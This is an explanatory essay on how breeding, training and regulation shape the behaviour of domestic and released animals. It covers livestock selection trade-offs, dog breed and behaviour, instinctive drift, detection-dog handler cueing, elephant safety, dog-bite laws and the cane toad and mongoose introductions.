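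Experiments suggest that breeding for weight changed how the birds regulate their appetite. Rauw and colleagues describe one in which researchers damaged part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control feeding, in hens from a heavy line and a light line. The light hens became obese, as expected, but the heavy hens did not, probably because selection had already impaired the mechanism that makes a bird stop eating. In another experiment, researchers could force-feed day-old chicks of the light line 150 per cent more food than they ate by choice, but could not overfeed chicks of the heavy line, apparently because those chicks already ate until their guts were full.

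The rationing has become harsher over time. *Effect of early photostimulation at 15-weeks of age and everyday spin feeding* notes that broilers' capacity for growth has risen for 50 years, while the recommended weights for their parents have stayed the same. Farmers therefore have to keep the parents further and further below the weight they would otherwise reach. Slower-growing breeds need less rationing, and some may need none.

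Selection for weight made male turkeys so heavy that they injured the hens' backs when mating. This could have stopped the selection, but breeders switched to artificial insemination, which let them continue.

The evidence on fertility in dairy cows is less consistent. In one 20-year selection experiment, high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive again after calving, compared with 74 for unselected cows, but the comparison covered only 20 animals. In a Jersey experiment with over a thousand records, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and another experiment with 625 cows showed no significant difference in the trend. Most field studies that Rauw and colleagues reviewed point to a genetic conflict between milk yield and fertility, though farmers complicate the data by giving their best milkers extra chances to conceive.

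Such conflicts may arise partly because an animal has limited resources. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* argues that selection for production can divert resources from other functions, and cites a meta-analysis in which selection for fast growth in poultry had a large negative effect on immune function. Breeders made matters worse by concentrating on profitable traits that were easy to record, such as growth, and neglecting health and welfare traits that were hard or expensive to measure, as van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) explain in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*. Many breeders have since widened their goals. After fertility problems in dairy cows became apparent around 2000, breeders gave much more weight to health and reproduction, according to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source on animal breeding.

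### What a dog's breed says about its behaviour

Livestock breeders usually have records of the trait they care about, but someone choosing a dog often has only its breed as a proxy for behaviour. Morrill, Hekman and colleagues tested this proxy in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), surveying the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and obtaining genetic data on 2,155. Among confirmed purebred dogs, breed explained on average about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour and about five times as much of the variation in the physical traits that define breeds.

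Even so, genetic differences explained more than a quarter of the variation in answers to 38 of 83 questions about dogs' behaviour. Estimated heritability was 53 per cent for retrieving and 67 per cent for sociability towards people (with a standard error of 13 points for sociability). Movement patterns such as retrieving, pointing and howling were generally more heritable than other behaviour. Biddability, or readiness to follow commands, was about 31 per cent heritable, and breed was somewhat useful for predicting it. How easily a dog is provoked was less heritable, and breed was almost useless for predicting it.

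Behaviour can be heritable and still differ little between breeds if most of the genetic variation lies within each breed. Modern breeds are less than 160 years old, and their breeders selected mainly for looks. DNA evidence supports this account, as 39 per cent of the regions associated with physical traits were unusually different between breeds, compared with 7 per cent of those associated with behaviour.

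Owners' answers may reflect a breed's reputation as well as the dog's behavior. Morrill and colleagues therefore also studied dogs of very mixed ancestry, whose breeds people are bad at guessing. Even among these dogs, those with more border collie ancestry were more biddable. But Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on sociability, even though owners of purebred Labradors rated their dogs as more sociable than average.

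Breed only weakly predicts how an individual dog behaves. If breed explains 9 per cent of the variance, the standard deviation within a breed is still about 95 per cent (√0.91) of that among all dogs, so knowing the breed reduces the likely error by only about 5 per cent. A golden retriever has a 40 per cent chance of scoring in the top quarter for sociability, compared with 22 per cent for a mixed-breed dog, but most golden retrievers still score below that quarter.

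American pit bull terriers were also 1.4 times as likely as a randomly chosen dog to score in the top quarter for sociability. Laws that restrict particular breeds assume that aggression is highly heritable and varies little within a breed. Hammond, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between “dangerous dogs” and other domestic dog breeds*, call these assumptions largely untested. The survey is evidence against them, but it covered pets, mostly in the United States. Lines that breeders still select for guarding or herding may differ more. A buyer would learn more about a particular dog by testing it than by relying on its breed.

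### Three ways that selection goes wrong

In some of these cases, breeders measured the wrong trait. Farmers want the whole cage to be productive, but breeders usually record the productivity of individual hens. Better measurement can fix this problem, and in Muir's experiment it did so without anyone having to study pecking, because the cage's output already reflected how the hens affected one another. It also helps to measure animals in the conditions where they will live. Commercial hens come from lines that breeders selected in cages for decades, and *Comparison of Changes in the Plumage and Body Condition* describes them as prone to feather pecking now that European farms keep them in large groups.

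Breeders can also select on a measured trait they really want and get a harmful one along with it, as when faster growth brought weak legs. Recording the linked trait as well lets them choose the exceptional animals that do well on both, but the main trait then improves more slowly. If breeders knew every animal's genetic values exactly, holding the linked trait constant would reduce progress in the main trait to √(1 − rA²) of what it would otherwise be, where rA is the genetic correlation between the two traits. At a correlation of 0.4, they would lose about 8 per cent of their progress, and at 0.9, more than half. At exactly 1 or −1, they could not change one trait without changing the other. Breeders also have to know which linked trait to record, and they may find out only after the damage is visible.

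Knowing about the damage may not be enough to prevent it. Poultry breeders have long known that the parents of broiler chickens go hungry. They could select for slower growth, but they accept the hunger because they are paid for fast growth.

Sometimes the breeder wants the harmful trait. People who bred dogs for fighting chose those that attacked other dogs and did not give up. A more reliable test of willingness to fight would have made their dogs more dangerous in fewer generations, because the response to selection rises with the accuracy of the breeder's choices. Preventing harm requires other people to restrain the breeder or control the dogs.

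## Training working animals and limiting the harm they do

Training influences when an animal acts on its drives, which are partly a result of breeding. A trainer usually chooses something the animal already wants, such as food or a game of tug, and gives it only when the animal behaves correctly.

### Reward training and instinctive drift

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this kind of learning by shutting young cats in boxes with different kinds of latches. A cat that worked the latch could get out and eat, and with repeated trials it became more likely to make the right movement. Thorndike concluded that an animal connects a response more firmly to a situation if satisfaction follows the response. This is the law of effect. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* traces its history. If an animal would never perform the desired act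 by chance, the trainer can build up the act in stages, a method called shaping. To get a pigeon to touch a spot on the wall, for example, the trainer first rewards it for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching it.

Keller and Marian Breland built a business on these methods. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shops, fairs and television. Many of the acts used things the animals already did. Ducks dabble for food, for example, so a duck dabbling over guitar strings seems to play the guitar (University of Central Arkansas, *Evolutionary Influences*).

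The Brelands found one of their best-known acts by accident. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before it was fed, but more than half the birds began to scratch at the floor while they waited, so the Brelands made the scratching part of the act. The chicken pulled a loop that started a tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched until the feeder opened. To audiences, it seemed to be dancing to a jukebox. The chicken only had to stand on the disc to be fed, but it might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a day of performances.

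Other animals learned an act and then got worse at it. The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box, and it quickly learned to pick up a single coin for food. When they introduced the box, the raccoon had trouble letting go of the coin. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. The Brelands then required two coins for each reward. The raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. It did this more and more, although it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

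The pigs' behaviour took longer to deteriorate. A pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward, and at first it ran eagerly back and forth. After some weeks or months it began to drop each coin repeatedly on the way, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. The Brelands suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, but making it hungrier strengthened the habit. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, so it could not earn enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

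The Brelands called this instinctive drift, in which learned behaviour gives way over time to the instinctive behaviour closest to it. Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs, which may strip the shell from a crayfish, so both animals were treating the coins somewhat as they would treat food. Drift is not inevitable. In another act, chickens had to peck a toy capsule off a slide. About a fifth began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor instead, but most of the others learned the task quickly. The Brelands chose their examples from a larger number of failures and gave few such rates, so their paper is better evidence that drift happens than of how often it does.

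Some behaviourists saw the paper as a betrayal. Marian Breland recalled in an interview, CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that B. F. Skinner, the leading researcher on reward training, felt the same way at first, though he and Breland later made up.

### Why reward did not prevent the drift

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested that the Brelands' animals were also learning the way Ivan Pavlov's dogs had. In Pavlovian learning, an animal comes to respond to a signal that predicts food, whether or not the response helps it get the food. The coin predicted food, so the pig began to treat the coin like food.

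Experiments on pigeons support this. In one, a light came on shortly before grain arrived, and the grain came whatever the bird did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning* reports that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the light at some point in 160 trials. In a second experiment, a peck at the light cancelled the grain on that trial. All ten birds trained this way from the start still began to peck, and nine kept pecking. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes pigeons in a long box with the light at one end and the food at the other. They went to peck the light even when the food was available so briefly that they missed it as a result.

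Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a mathematical model of the pigeon that loses grain by pecking. The bird learns from experience that holding back is worth 1 unit of food and pecking is worth 0. Once it has learned this, the probability p that it holds back is:

p = σ(µ[(1 − ω) − ωv])

Here v is the average amount of food the bird expects when the light comes on, and ω is the weight, between 0 and 1, of its inborn urge to peck at things that predict food. The number µ sets how consistently the bird takes the more attractive option. The logistic function, σ, converts the result into a probability, mapping 0 to one half.

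The bird eats only when it holds back, so v settles at the same value as p. If µ is 5 and there is no inborn urge to peck (ω = 0), the bird holds back on more than 99 per cent of trials. This falls to about 95 per cent at ω = 0.2 and about 38 per cent at ω = 0.8, even though the bird has learned that holding back brings food. A bird that gets more food also comes to expect more, which strengthens its urge to peck. This may be why the Brelands' animals got worse after a good start. The model shows only that the conflict could cause such failures, because Dayan and colleagues chose the values of ω rather than measuring them in animals.

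A trainer cannot easily remove the conflict, because there are always objects in view during reward training, and those objects come to predict the reward. But the trainer can choose a task that suits the instinct, as the Brelands did with the dancing chicken, or keep the animal away from the object that sets the instinct off. One of their chickens played a miniature baseball game by pulling a loop to swing a bat, while a cage kept it off the field. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, chickens that had learned the game well chased the ball all over the place, and the Brelands had to put the cage back.

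### Learning the handler instead of the task

An animal can also earn its reward in a way the trainer has not noticed. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Without realizing it, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up slightly at the right number, and Hans used these movements as cues to start and stop tapping. Even after Pfungst discovered the cues, he had trouble suppressing them.

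A detection dog could also learn to follow its handler's cues. It gets a reward for alerting, usually by sitting or barking, where it smells drugs or explosives. If the handler knows where the trainer hid the sample, both the smell and the handler's behaviour predict the reward, and the dog may come to rely on either. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists cues that Papet saw handlers give in training and testing, including staring at the hiding place, tightening the leash, slowing down and reaching for the reward too soon.

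Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's expectations affect the outcome of a search. They recruited 18 certified police teams and had each search four rooms of a church twice. They told the handlers that any room might hold up to three target scents and that red paper would mark a scent in two of the rooms, but no room held drugs or explosives. One room had red paper, one had hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs, one had both, and one had neither.

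The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. Only 21 of the 144 searches were free of alerts, according to AviationPros, and only one team made no false alerts. In the rooms with red paper, alerts were more common at the paper than elsewhere. There were also more alerts at the paper than at the sausages and balls, which suggests that the handler's beliefs mattered more than the dog's interest. But the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, perhaps because the handlers had reason to expect a scent in every room.

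Ensminger and Papet criticised the experiment on several grounds. At the start of each day, an experimenter had briefly carried wrapped marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms, so some smell may have lingered in any of them. Lingering smell would not explain why the alerts clustered at the paper. The lack of video is a more serious problem. A handler may have cued the dog, or may have reported an alert when the dog did nothing unusual, and readers cannot tell from the data which happened. Lit, a former dog handler, called for a filmed repeat, according to UC Davis (2011), and later described the study to NPR as "a real career-ender".

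In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional and 39 sport teams searching three areas, the last of which was empty. Half the handlers knew that there were only two samples in total, and the other half did not know the number. In the empty area, 40 per cent of professional teams and 51 per cent of sport teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of samples made no significant difference. But informed and uninformed handlers afterwards reported similar expectations of finding something there. The experiment may therefore have failed to change what handlers believed, and it provides little evidence about what happens when someone convinces a handler that drugs are present.

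The films showed that handlers can also miss what a dog has noticed. When professional teams failed to find a sample, the dogs had still sniffed at it for about nine and a half seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby.

Detection dogs can also miss explosives. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 working American teams against a national standard that requires a team to find 90 per cent of samples and falsely alert at fewer than 10 per cent of the other items. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day passed. The best found 88 per cent with a false-alert rate of 6 per cent, and 46 teams found less than 70 per cent. Some of the explosives are hard to obtain, so many dogs had probably practised little with them.

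The details suggest that the dogs had learned the conditions of their training along with the task. At one site, where the boxes were taped shut, teams found one explosive 5 per cent of the time on the first day and 67 per cent on the second. Many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes. The dogs also gave false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store samples. A dog whose training samples always come in such bags has no reason to learn that the bag is not the target.

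Detection dogs can do much better in simpler settings. In *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds*, 34 drug dogs found about 98 to 100 per cent of the samples, with false-alert rates of 4 per cent for Belgian Malinois and 11 per cent for German shepherds. The researchers cautioned that the test setting lacked the distractions of real work.

The worst results came from tests of a different skill, mantrailing, in which a dog smells an item belonging to one person and is supposed to follow that person's trail. Volmary (2026), in *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, tested 70 dogs at crossings where four people had just walked off in different directions. Neither the handler nor the person accompanying the team knew which trail was correct. The dogs chose correctly in 18 per cent of 94 trials, against the 20 per cent expected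 by chance, and those that succeeded did not do so consistently when retested. About 60 per cent of the dogs had passed at least part of a mantrailing examination. Volmary often saw the dogs rely on social cues and other cues besides scent, which can work well in training if somebody present knows the way.

Trainers can make such shortcuts less useful by hiding the answer from everyone near the dog and by including searches with nothing to find. Some researchers also have handlers turn their backs until the dog has chosen, as in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*. These precautions can still fail, as in *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, where a dog was looking for adders' winter shelters. Its handler unintentionally steered it to the right place during a search meant to be double-blind, probably because of knowledge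 from earlier surveys.

American police can use a detection dog's alert to justify searching a car. If the dog is only reflecting an officer's hunch, its alert adds no evidence. In 2011 the Florida Supreme Court required evidence of how often a dog had alerted in the field when there was nothing to find. The US Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2013 and held that certification or recent training can be enough to establish a dog's reliability, although defendants may still challenge it.

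### Guide dogs and livestock guardian dogs

Guide-dog schools have an unusual amount of control over their animals. Many breed their own dogs, place the pups with families for about a year, train them for several months and test them before matching each dog with a blind person. They can also breed from lines that have done well. Even so, schools commonly qualify only between half and three quarters of the dogs they raise. Dogs often fail because they are fearful or easily distracted, and schools usually place them as pets or in other kinds of work.

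A guide dog's owner decides where to go and tells the dog to move forward, but the dog must refuse if a car is coming or there is a drop ahead. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. They first teach the dog to obey the command reliably, then give the command when obeying would be dangerous, for instance as a colleague drives a car towards them, and reward the dog for stopping or backing away. The dog only needs to recognise the kinds of danger it has practised with, not understand its owner's welfare in general. The owner also keeps control of the route, so a mistaken refusal usually causes only a short delay.

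Livestock guardian dogs work with much less supervision. Farmers put pups of suitable breeds among sheep or goats when the pups are a few weeks old and form social attachments easily. The grown dog stays with the flock, barks at predators and blocks their way. Most of these dogs learn few commands, and they often work at night with nobody nearby.

Most of the evidence that livestock guardian dogs reduce losses comes from surveys of farmers. Andelt and Hopper (2000), in *Livestock guard dogs reduce predation on domestic sheep in Colorado*, found that producers without dogs lost 5.9 times as large a share of their lambs to predators as producers with dogs in 1986, and 2.1 times as large a share in 1993. Van Bommel and Johnson (2012), in *Good dog!*, surveyed 150 Australian producers who used the dogs. About 66 per cent said attacks had stopped since they got the dogs, and another 30 per cent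 said attacks had decreased.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. Farmers who buy guardian dogs may also take better care of their flocks in other ways, and farmers whose dogs failed may have given them up before the surveys. Still, the reported effects are large and come from places with quite different predators.

Some of the dogs wander off, and young ones may chase or injure lambs in play. Others kill wildlife or threaten walkers and their pets. A dog that drives off every stranger is useful on a remote pasture but can be dangerous where a footpath crosses the field. Farmers correct or replace dogs that harm the stock, and many put up signs to warn walkers.

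### Elephants

People have worked with elephants for thousands of years, mostly by taming wild ones. Even calves born to working mothers in Myanmar's timber camps often have wild fathers, because the camps let the elephants loose in the forest at night. Working elephants can learn dozens of commands and solve unfamiliar problems, but selective breeding has not made them less dangerous.

Traditional trainers confine a newly caught elephant or tie it with ropes until it stops resisting, often hurting it. A handler, or mahout, then teaches it commands with rewards and a hooked stick. Many mahouts work with the same elephant for years and learn to read its moods. Even a well-trained elephant typically spends part of its time in chains or hobbles, because no person is strong enough to hold it back.

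Training is least reliable when a bull elephant is in musth, a recurring state in which his testosterone rises to many times its usual level. He dribbles urine, glands near his eyes leak fluid, and he often becomes aggressive, even towards a mahout he has known for years. Musth can last from days to months. Mahouts usually look for the early signs, take the bull off work and chain him away from people until musth passes. This works because the signs are visible, but females and bulls outside musth also kill people.

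The American zoo specialist John Lehnhardt estimated in 1991 that elephants were killing about one of the roughly 600 elephant handlers in the United States each year. At that rate, someone who handled elephants for 30 years would have about a one in twenty chance of being killed. The estimate is old and based on few deaths, but it covers professionals who knew their animals.

In 2011 the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits American zoos, told its members to keep a barrier between elephants and keepers during routine care by 2014. The keeper now asks the elephant to present a foot or an ear at an opening and rewards it with food, and the elephant is free to walk away. Under the older system, the keeper stood beside the elephant and had to stay dominant to be safe. With a barrier, the keeper's safety depends much less on the elephant's obedience. But barriers are hard to use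 in timber work or temple processions.

### Deaths and injuries from dogs

Dogs have been under human influence for far longer than any other animal, and they still kill people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 468 deaths from dog bites and strikes between 2011 and 2021. Yearly deaths ranged from 31 to 81, with the most in 2021. The country has more than 80 million dogs, so this averages roughly one death a year for every two million dogs. In England and Wales, dogs killed about three people a year between 2001 and 2021, but 16 in 2023.

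Injuries are far more common. Tulloch and colleagues (2021) found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15.0 in 2018, with most of the rise among adults. These figures leave out bites that people treat at home. They also don't measure the worst harm dogs do worldwide, which is spreading rabies. The World Health Organization estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, nearly all of them infected by dogs. Vaccinating dogs prevents this without changing how they behave.

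### Rules for dogs and their owners

Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975 forbids the use of a guard dog on business premises unless a capable handler is there and has the dog under control, or the dog is tied up so that it cannot roam. The premises must also have a warning at each entrance. The Act in effect does not rely on a guard dog's own judgement about intruders, since a dog cannot tell a burglar from a child who has climbed the fence to fetch a ball.

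Liability rules give owners a reason to take care by making them pay for the harm their animals do. In some American states, dog owners are liable for a bite mainly if they had reason to know the dog was dangerous, which in practice can excuse a first bite. Many other states hold owners liable even if the dog had never shown aggression. The stricter rule encourages owners to take precautions before the first injury, but it works less well on owners who have neither money nor insurance.

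Those owners can face criminal charges. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to let any dog be dangerously out of control, and since 2014 this has applied in private homes as well as in public. An owner in England and Wales can go to prison for up to 14 years if the dog kills someone. A court can also order the dog's destruction, or let it live on conditions such as wearing a muzzle and a lead. Destruction stops that dog from biting again, but usually after someone has already been hurt.

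Breed bans are meant to prevent the first attack. The 1991 Act banned four types, including the pit bull terrier. Breed is a poor predictor of how a dog will behave, as the survey by Morrill and colleagues showed, but it is a much better predictor of size and strength, which affect how badly a bite injures someone. A ban could therefore reduce deaths without much reducing the number of bites.

Studies of dog breed bans have had different results. Nilson and colleagues (2018) looked at hospital-treated bites in Odense, Denmark, before and after the country banned 13 breeds in 2010, and found no effect. Raghavan and colleagues (2013) found that in parts of Manitoba, Canada, that adopted bans, hospital admissions for dog bites fell from 3.5 to 2.8 per 100,000 people a year. The Canadian study counted only injuries that needed a hospital stay, so both results may be right if bans mainly prevent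 severe bites. But other things changed over the same years, and deaths were too rare for either study to show much about them.

Britain has recently tried a ban on a larger scale. The XL Bully is a heavy, muscular type of dog that became popular there around 2020, and news reports linked it to a large share of the fatal attacks that followed. Since the end of 2023, it has been illegal in England and Wales to sell, breed or give away an XL Bully, or to take one out in public without a muzzle and a lead. Since February 2024, owners have also needed a certificate of exemption, which requires them to neuter the dog and have insurance for injuries it causes to others. Officials had suggested there were about 10,000 of these dogs, but owners registered more than 50,000.

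The rules identify an XL Bully by its build, including a minimum height of 51 centimetres for males and 48 for females, whatever its parentage or behaviour. The requirement to wear a muzzle in public therefore covers gentle dogs that fit the description but not aggressive dogs of other types. Breeders could also avoid the rules by producing an equally powerful dog that looks different. The muzzle limits what an existing XL Bully can do in public, and mandatory neutering should make the type disappear as the registered dogs die.

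Police figures for 2024 did not show an overall fall in dog attacks. This is weak evidence against the XL Bully ban, because XL Bullies were a small minority of British dogs and most of the registered ones were still alive. The ban also requires muzzles only in public, and many of the worst attacks happen in the home. A fairer test would be whether deaths and severe injuries fall over the dogs' lifetimes, and whether another powerful type replaces them.

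## Predators released against pests that became pests themselves

People who release a predator to control a pest have little control over it beyond choosing the species, whereas a court can order an owner to muzzle a dangerous dog. Three such releases became standard warnings: the cane toad in Queensland, the small Indian mongoose in Jamaica and Hawaii, and the rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands. Biological control usually does much less harm, but these cases show how a predator can ruin the plan by behaving as it always has.

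### Cane toads in Queensland

White grubs, the larvae of native beetles, eat the roots of sugar cane and kill the plants. Griggs (2005), in *Entomology in the Service of the State*, describes recurring outbreaks between 1880 and 1950 that cost growers and millers a great deal of money. Up to 13 species of beetle caused the damage, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. The Queensland government set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900 under pressure from growers. Over the next 35 years, its entomologists tried insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and native insects, but these either failed or cost too much.

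The idea of using toads came from Puerto Rico. Arthur Bell, a plant pathologist at the bureau, attended a conference of sugar scientists there in 1932, where Raquel Dexter reported from dissections that the island's imported toads ate the beetles whose grubs damaged the cane. The grubs had also become scarcer since the toads arrived, and in 1934 *Nature* ran an item headed "Toads save sugar crop". But those years were also unusually wet in Puerto Rico, so the weather may have reduced the grubs. Australian scientists were also optimistic because an imported moth had recently destroyed vast stands of prickly pear cactus in Queensland.

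In June 1935 the bureau's entomologist Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads in Hawaii, and 101 of them reached the experiment station near Gordonvale alive. They bred in an enclosure there, and on 19 August, 58 days after they arrived, the bureau released 2,400 of their young. Downie (2023) puts the number of toadlets eventually bred from the imported animals at 62,000. PestSmart quotes Griggs as finding no evidence that the entomologists tested whether the toads ate Queensland's cane beetles. Mungomery had himself warned in print, the year before the release, that a project of this kind was "not to be embarked upon lightheartedly" (quoted in Shine and Phillips 2014, *Unwelcome and unpredictable*).

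A simple feeding test might not have helped, however. Toads eat most insects that they can catch and swallow, so they would probably have eaten cane beetles in a cage, but they seldom met the beetles in the wild. A Rockhampton newspaper explained why in 1935, in an article reprinted in Miller's *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (2012). In Puerto Rico the adult beetles fed in trees at night and went back into the soil each morning, passing the toads both ways. Queensland's greyback beetles stayed among the trees for about 14 days between emerging from the ground and returning to lay eggs, and their grubs lived underground. The newspaper concluded that the outcome would depend on how long the beetles were within the toads' reach. It expected observers to determine this once the toads were numerous, but by then it would be too late to reverse the release.

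Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the releases. They suggest that the toads may even have helped the pests. The toads ate ants and poisoned monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles. They may also have increased the number of rats and other rodents that gnaw cane, because these rodents can eat toads safely. The toads may still have had some small benefit that the production record doesn't show, since weather and farming methods also affect the harvest. But even Bell, by then the bureau's director, said in 1947 that the toads had not been much use against cane beetles, though he credited them with controlling another pest, the beetle borer. Three years later Mungomery wrote a history of the bureau's work on insects without mentioning toads.

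Cane toads did most of their damage to wildlife by poisoning the animals that ate them. Their poison is unlike anything in Australian frogs, so predators that had always eaten frogs safely died after biting a toad. *New Weapons in the Toad Toolkit* (Tingley, Capon and Shine, 2017) lists marsupial quolls, freshwater crocodiles, monitor lizards, skinks and snakes among the victims.

The losses varied greatly between species and places. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) counted two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites, some free of toads and others occupied by them for up to 80 years. Yellow-spotted monitors, which hunt beside tropical rivers and wetlands, were much scarcer wherever toads had arrived, and at most sites they had not recovered. Lace monitors, which live in the eastern forests and often feed in trees, were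 about as common at sites with toads as at sites without them.

*Invasional meltdown-under?* followed three sites in north-western Australia for 11 years, before and after the toads came, and found that two species of monitor declined by 97 to 99 per cent. Following the same sites over time reduces the risk of mistaking some other difference between sites for an effect of toads. Pettit and colleagues also point to experiments in which researchers taught wild yellow-spotted monitors to avoid toads, which reduced the losses. This is strong evidence that eating toads was killing the monitors.

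Yellow-spotted monitors remain common alongside toads in a few places. Pettit and colleagues noticed that these places tend to have plenty of other food, such as turtle eggs on a beach or waste from a fish farm, but they have not tested whether this explains why the monitors remain common. Findings on other predators are also mixed. One team reported mass deaths of freshwater crocodiles in the Northern Territory, while another found almost no effect at Lake Argyle in Western Australia. Laboratory tests of the toads' poison led researchers to expect declines in tropical snakes, but field counts did not show them.

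The loss of a predator to toads can also affect animals that have no contact with toads. At the three north-western sites, cameras and track stations detected feral cats more than ten times as often within five years after monitor lizard numbers collapsed. The cats may have been eating food that the lizards no longer took, although three sites are too few to confirm this.

### Mongooses in Jamaica and Hawaii

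By the 1870s, Jamaican planters had fought rats in their cane for nearly two centuries. An estimate cited in Holmes's *A plague of weasels and ticks* (2023) put the rats' share at about a fifth of a large estate's produce. People had already tried several animals against them. They imported ferrets, but burrowing fleas killed them. A Cuban ant reduced the rats in some districts, but it also killed chickens, puppies and calves. In 1844 Anthony Davis brought in about two dozen cane toads from Barbados to eat young rats. The toads were no use against rats, and they attacked poultry. Mungomery took the same species to Queensland in 1935.

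The planter William Bancroft Espeut chose the mongoose on his wife's advice. She had kept one as a pet in Ceylon and had often seen it kill rats. A ship's captain told him that a mongoose had cleared his ship of rats in a few weeks, and friends who had lived in India also spoke well of the animal. In February 1872 Espeut received four males and five females from India, at a cost of £9, and released them on his estate.

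Ten years later Espeut reported in *On the Acclimatization of the Indian Mungoos in Jamaica* that rat damage had fallen within six months and that within two years he had almost stopped spending money on rat control. Neighbours who had laughed at him paid trappers for mongooses stolen from his land. Jamaica's cocoa exports rose from 311 hundredweight in 1875 to 3,304 in 1880, an increase he attributed to the lack of rats. Espeut valued the benefit to the island at £150,000 a year, and the government botanist put it at £100,000 or more. Espeut was not a neutral witness, and other things could have increased cocoa exports, but the botanist's estimate and the neighbours' purchases suggest that the early benefit was real.

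Other planters had less success with mongooses from London dealers. *Rats and the mongoose in Jamaica* (Lewis, 1953) quotes an estate owner who said these captive-bred animals were "literally afraid of a rat". Espeut's mongooses had come directly from India, so mongooses seem to need some experience to become good rat-killers.

Mongooses reached Hawaii in 1883. A Honolulu newspaper item, reproduced in Nupepa's *Mongoose, where it all began, 1883*, credits the sugar planter W. H. Purvis with bringing seven from India and Africa. Purvis said he had watched mongooses in their native home and that they left poultry alone but had a "perfectly insatiable appetite for killing rats". Planters also imported mongooses from Jamaica, and Images of Old Hawaiʻi cites early reports of a marked drop in rats on the plantations.

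Mongooses eat rats, even though mongooses are active only by day and rats are mostly active at night. A popular story wrongly holds that this difference meant the plan could never have worked. Hays and Conant, in *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species* (2007), collected studies of mongoose droppings and stomach contents from places where people had introduced the animal. The table gives the share of each type of food in five of these studies.

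| Place | Samples | Mammals | Birds | Reptiles and amphibians | Invertebrates | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Croix | 36 | 18% | 5% | 9% | 59% | 11% |
| Puerto Rico | 56 | 3% | 0% | 6% | 70% | 11% |
| Fiji | 4,404 | 10% | 4% | 19% | 44% | 23% |
| Korčula, Croatia | 126 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 45% |
| Hawaii | 86 | 29% | 8% | 0% | 45% | 18% |

Nearly all the mammals were rats and mice. In a later Hawaiian study, 39 per cent of droppings contained mammal remains. The Fijian study, by far the largest, is the most informative because it separated the samples by habitat. Rats were the mongooses' most common food in cane fields, where the planters wanted them eaten, but almost everywhere else it was something different, such as crabs in mangroves and cockroaches in towns.

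Diet studies cannot show whether mongooses kept rats scarce, since a predator can eat many rats without reducing their number. The field evidence is mixed. Hays and Conant report that most published accounts from Hawaii describe the mongoose as an excellent ratter in cane fields, though planters no longer needed it once they had better poisons. In Trinidad, rats became rare in the cane after mongooses arrived, but on St Croix some fields were still losing a quarter of their crop to rats in the 1950s. This partial failure may have had more to do with where rats nest than with when they are active, since mongooses rarely climb. On several islands, ground-nesting Norway rats are less common where there are mongooses, while tree-nesting roof rats are more common.

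The mongoose's damage to native animals is harder to measure than its reputation suggests, because the evidence here is complaints from many people rather than counts of animals. A committee appointed by Jamaica's governor in 1890 blamed the mongoose for the extinction of several birds. Barbados had protected mongooses by law since 1881, but by 1905 it was paying threepence for each dead one. Jamaicans also complained of a plague of ticks, and many thought the mongoose had caused it by eating the birds and lizards that fed on ticks. Holmes quotes a doctor who suspected that the ticks had arrived with Central American cattle.

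Later writers sometimes blamed mongooses for extinctions that happened before they arrived. The Jamaican poorwill, a nocturnal bird, was last seen in 1859, and the last official sighting of the St Croix racer, a snake, was 25 years before mongooses reached the island. Hays and Conant conclude that mongooses can be confidently linked to the extinction of only three vertebrates (the barred-wing rail of Fiji, the Jamaica petrel and a snake on Hispaniola), and that there is some doubt even about those. Rats, cats and forest clearing had already done much of the damage on most islands.

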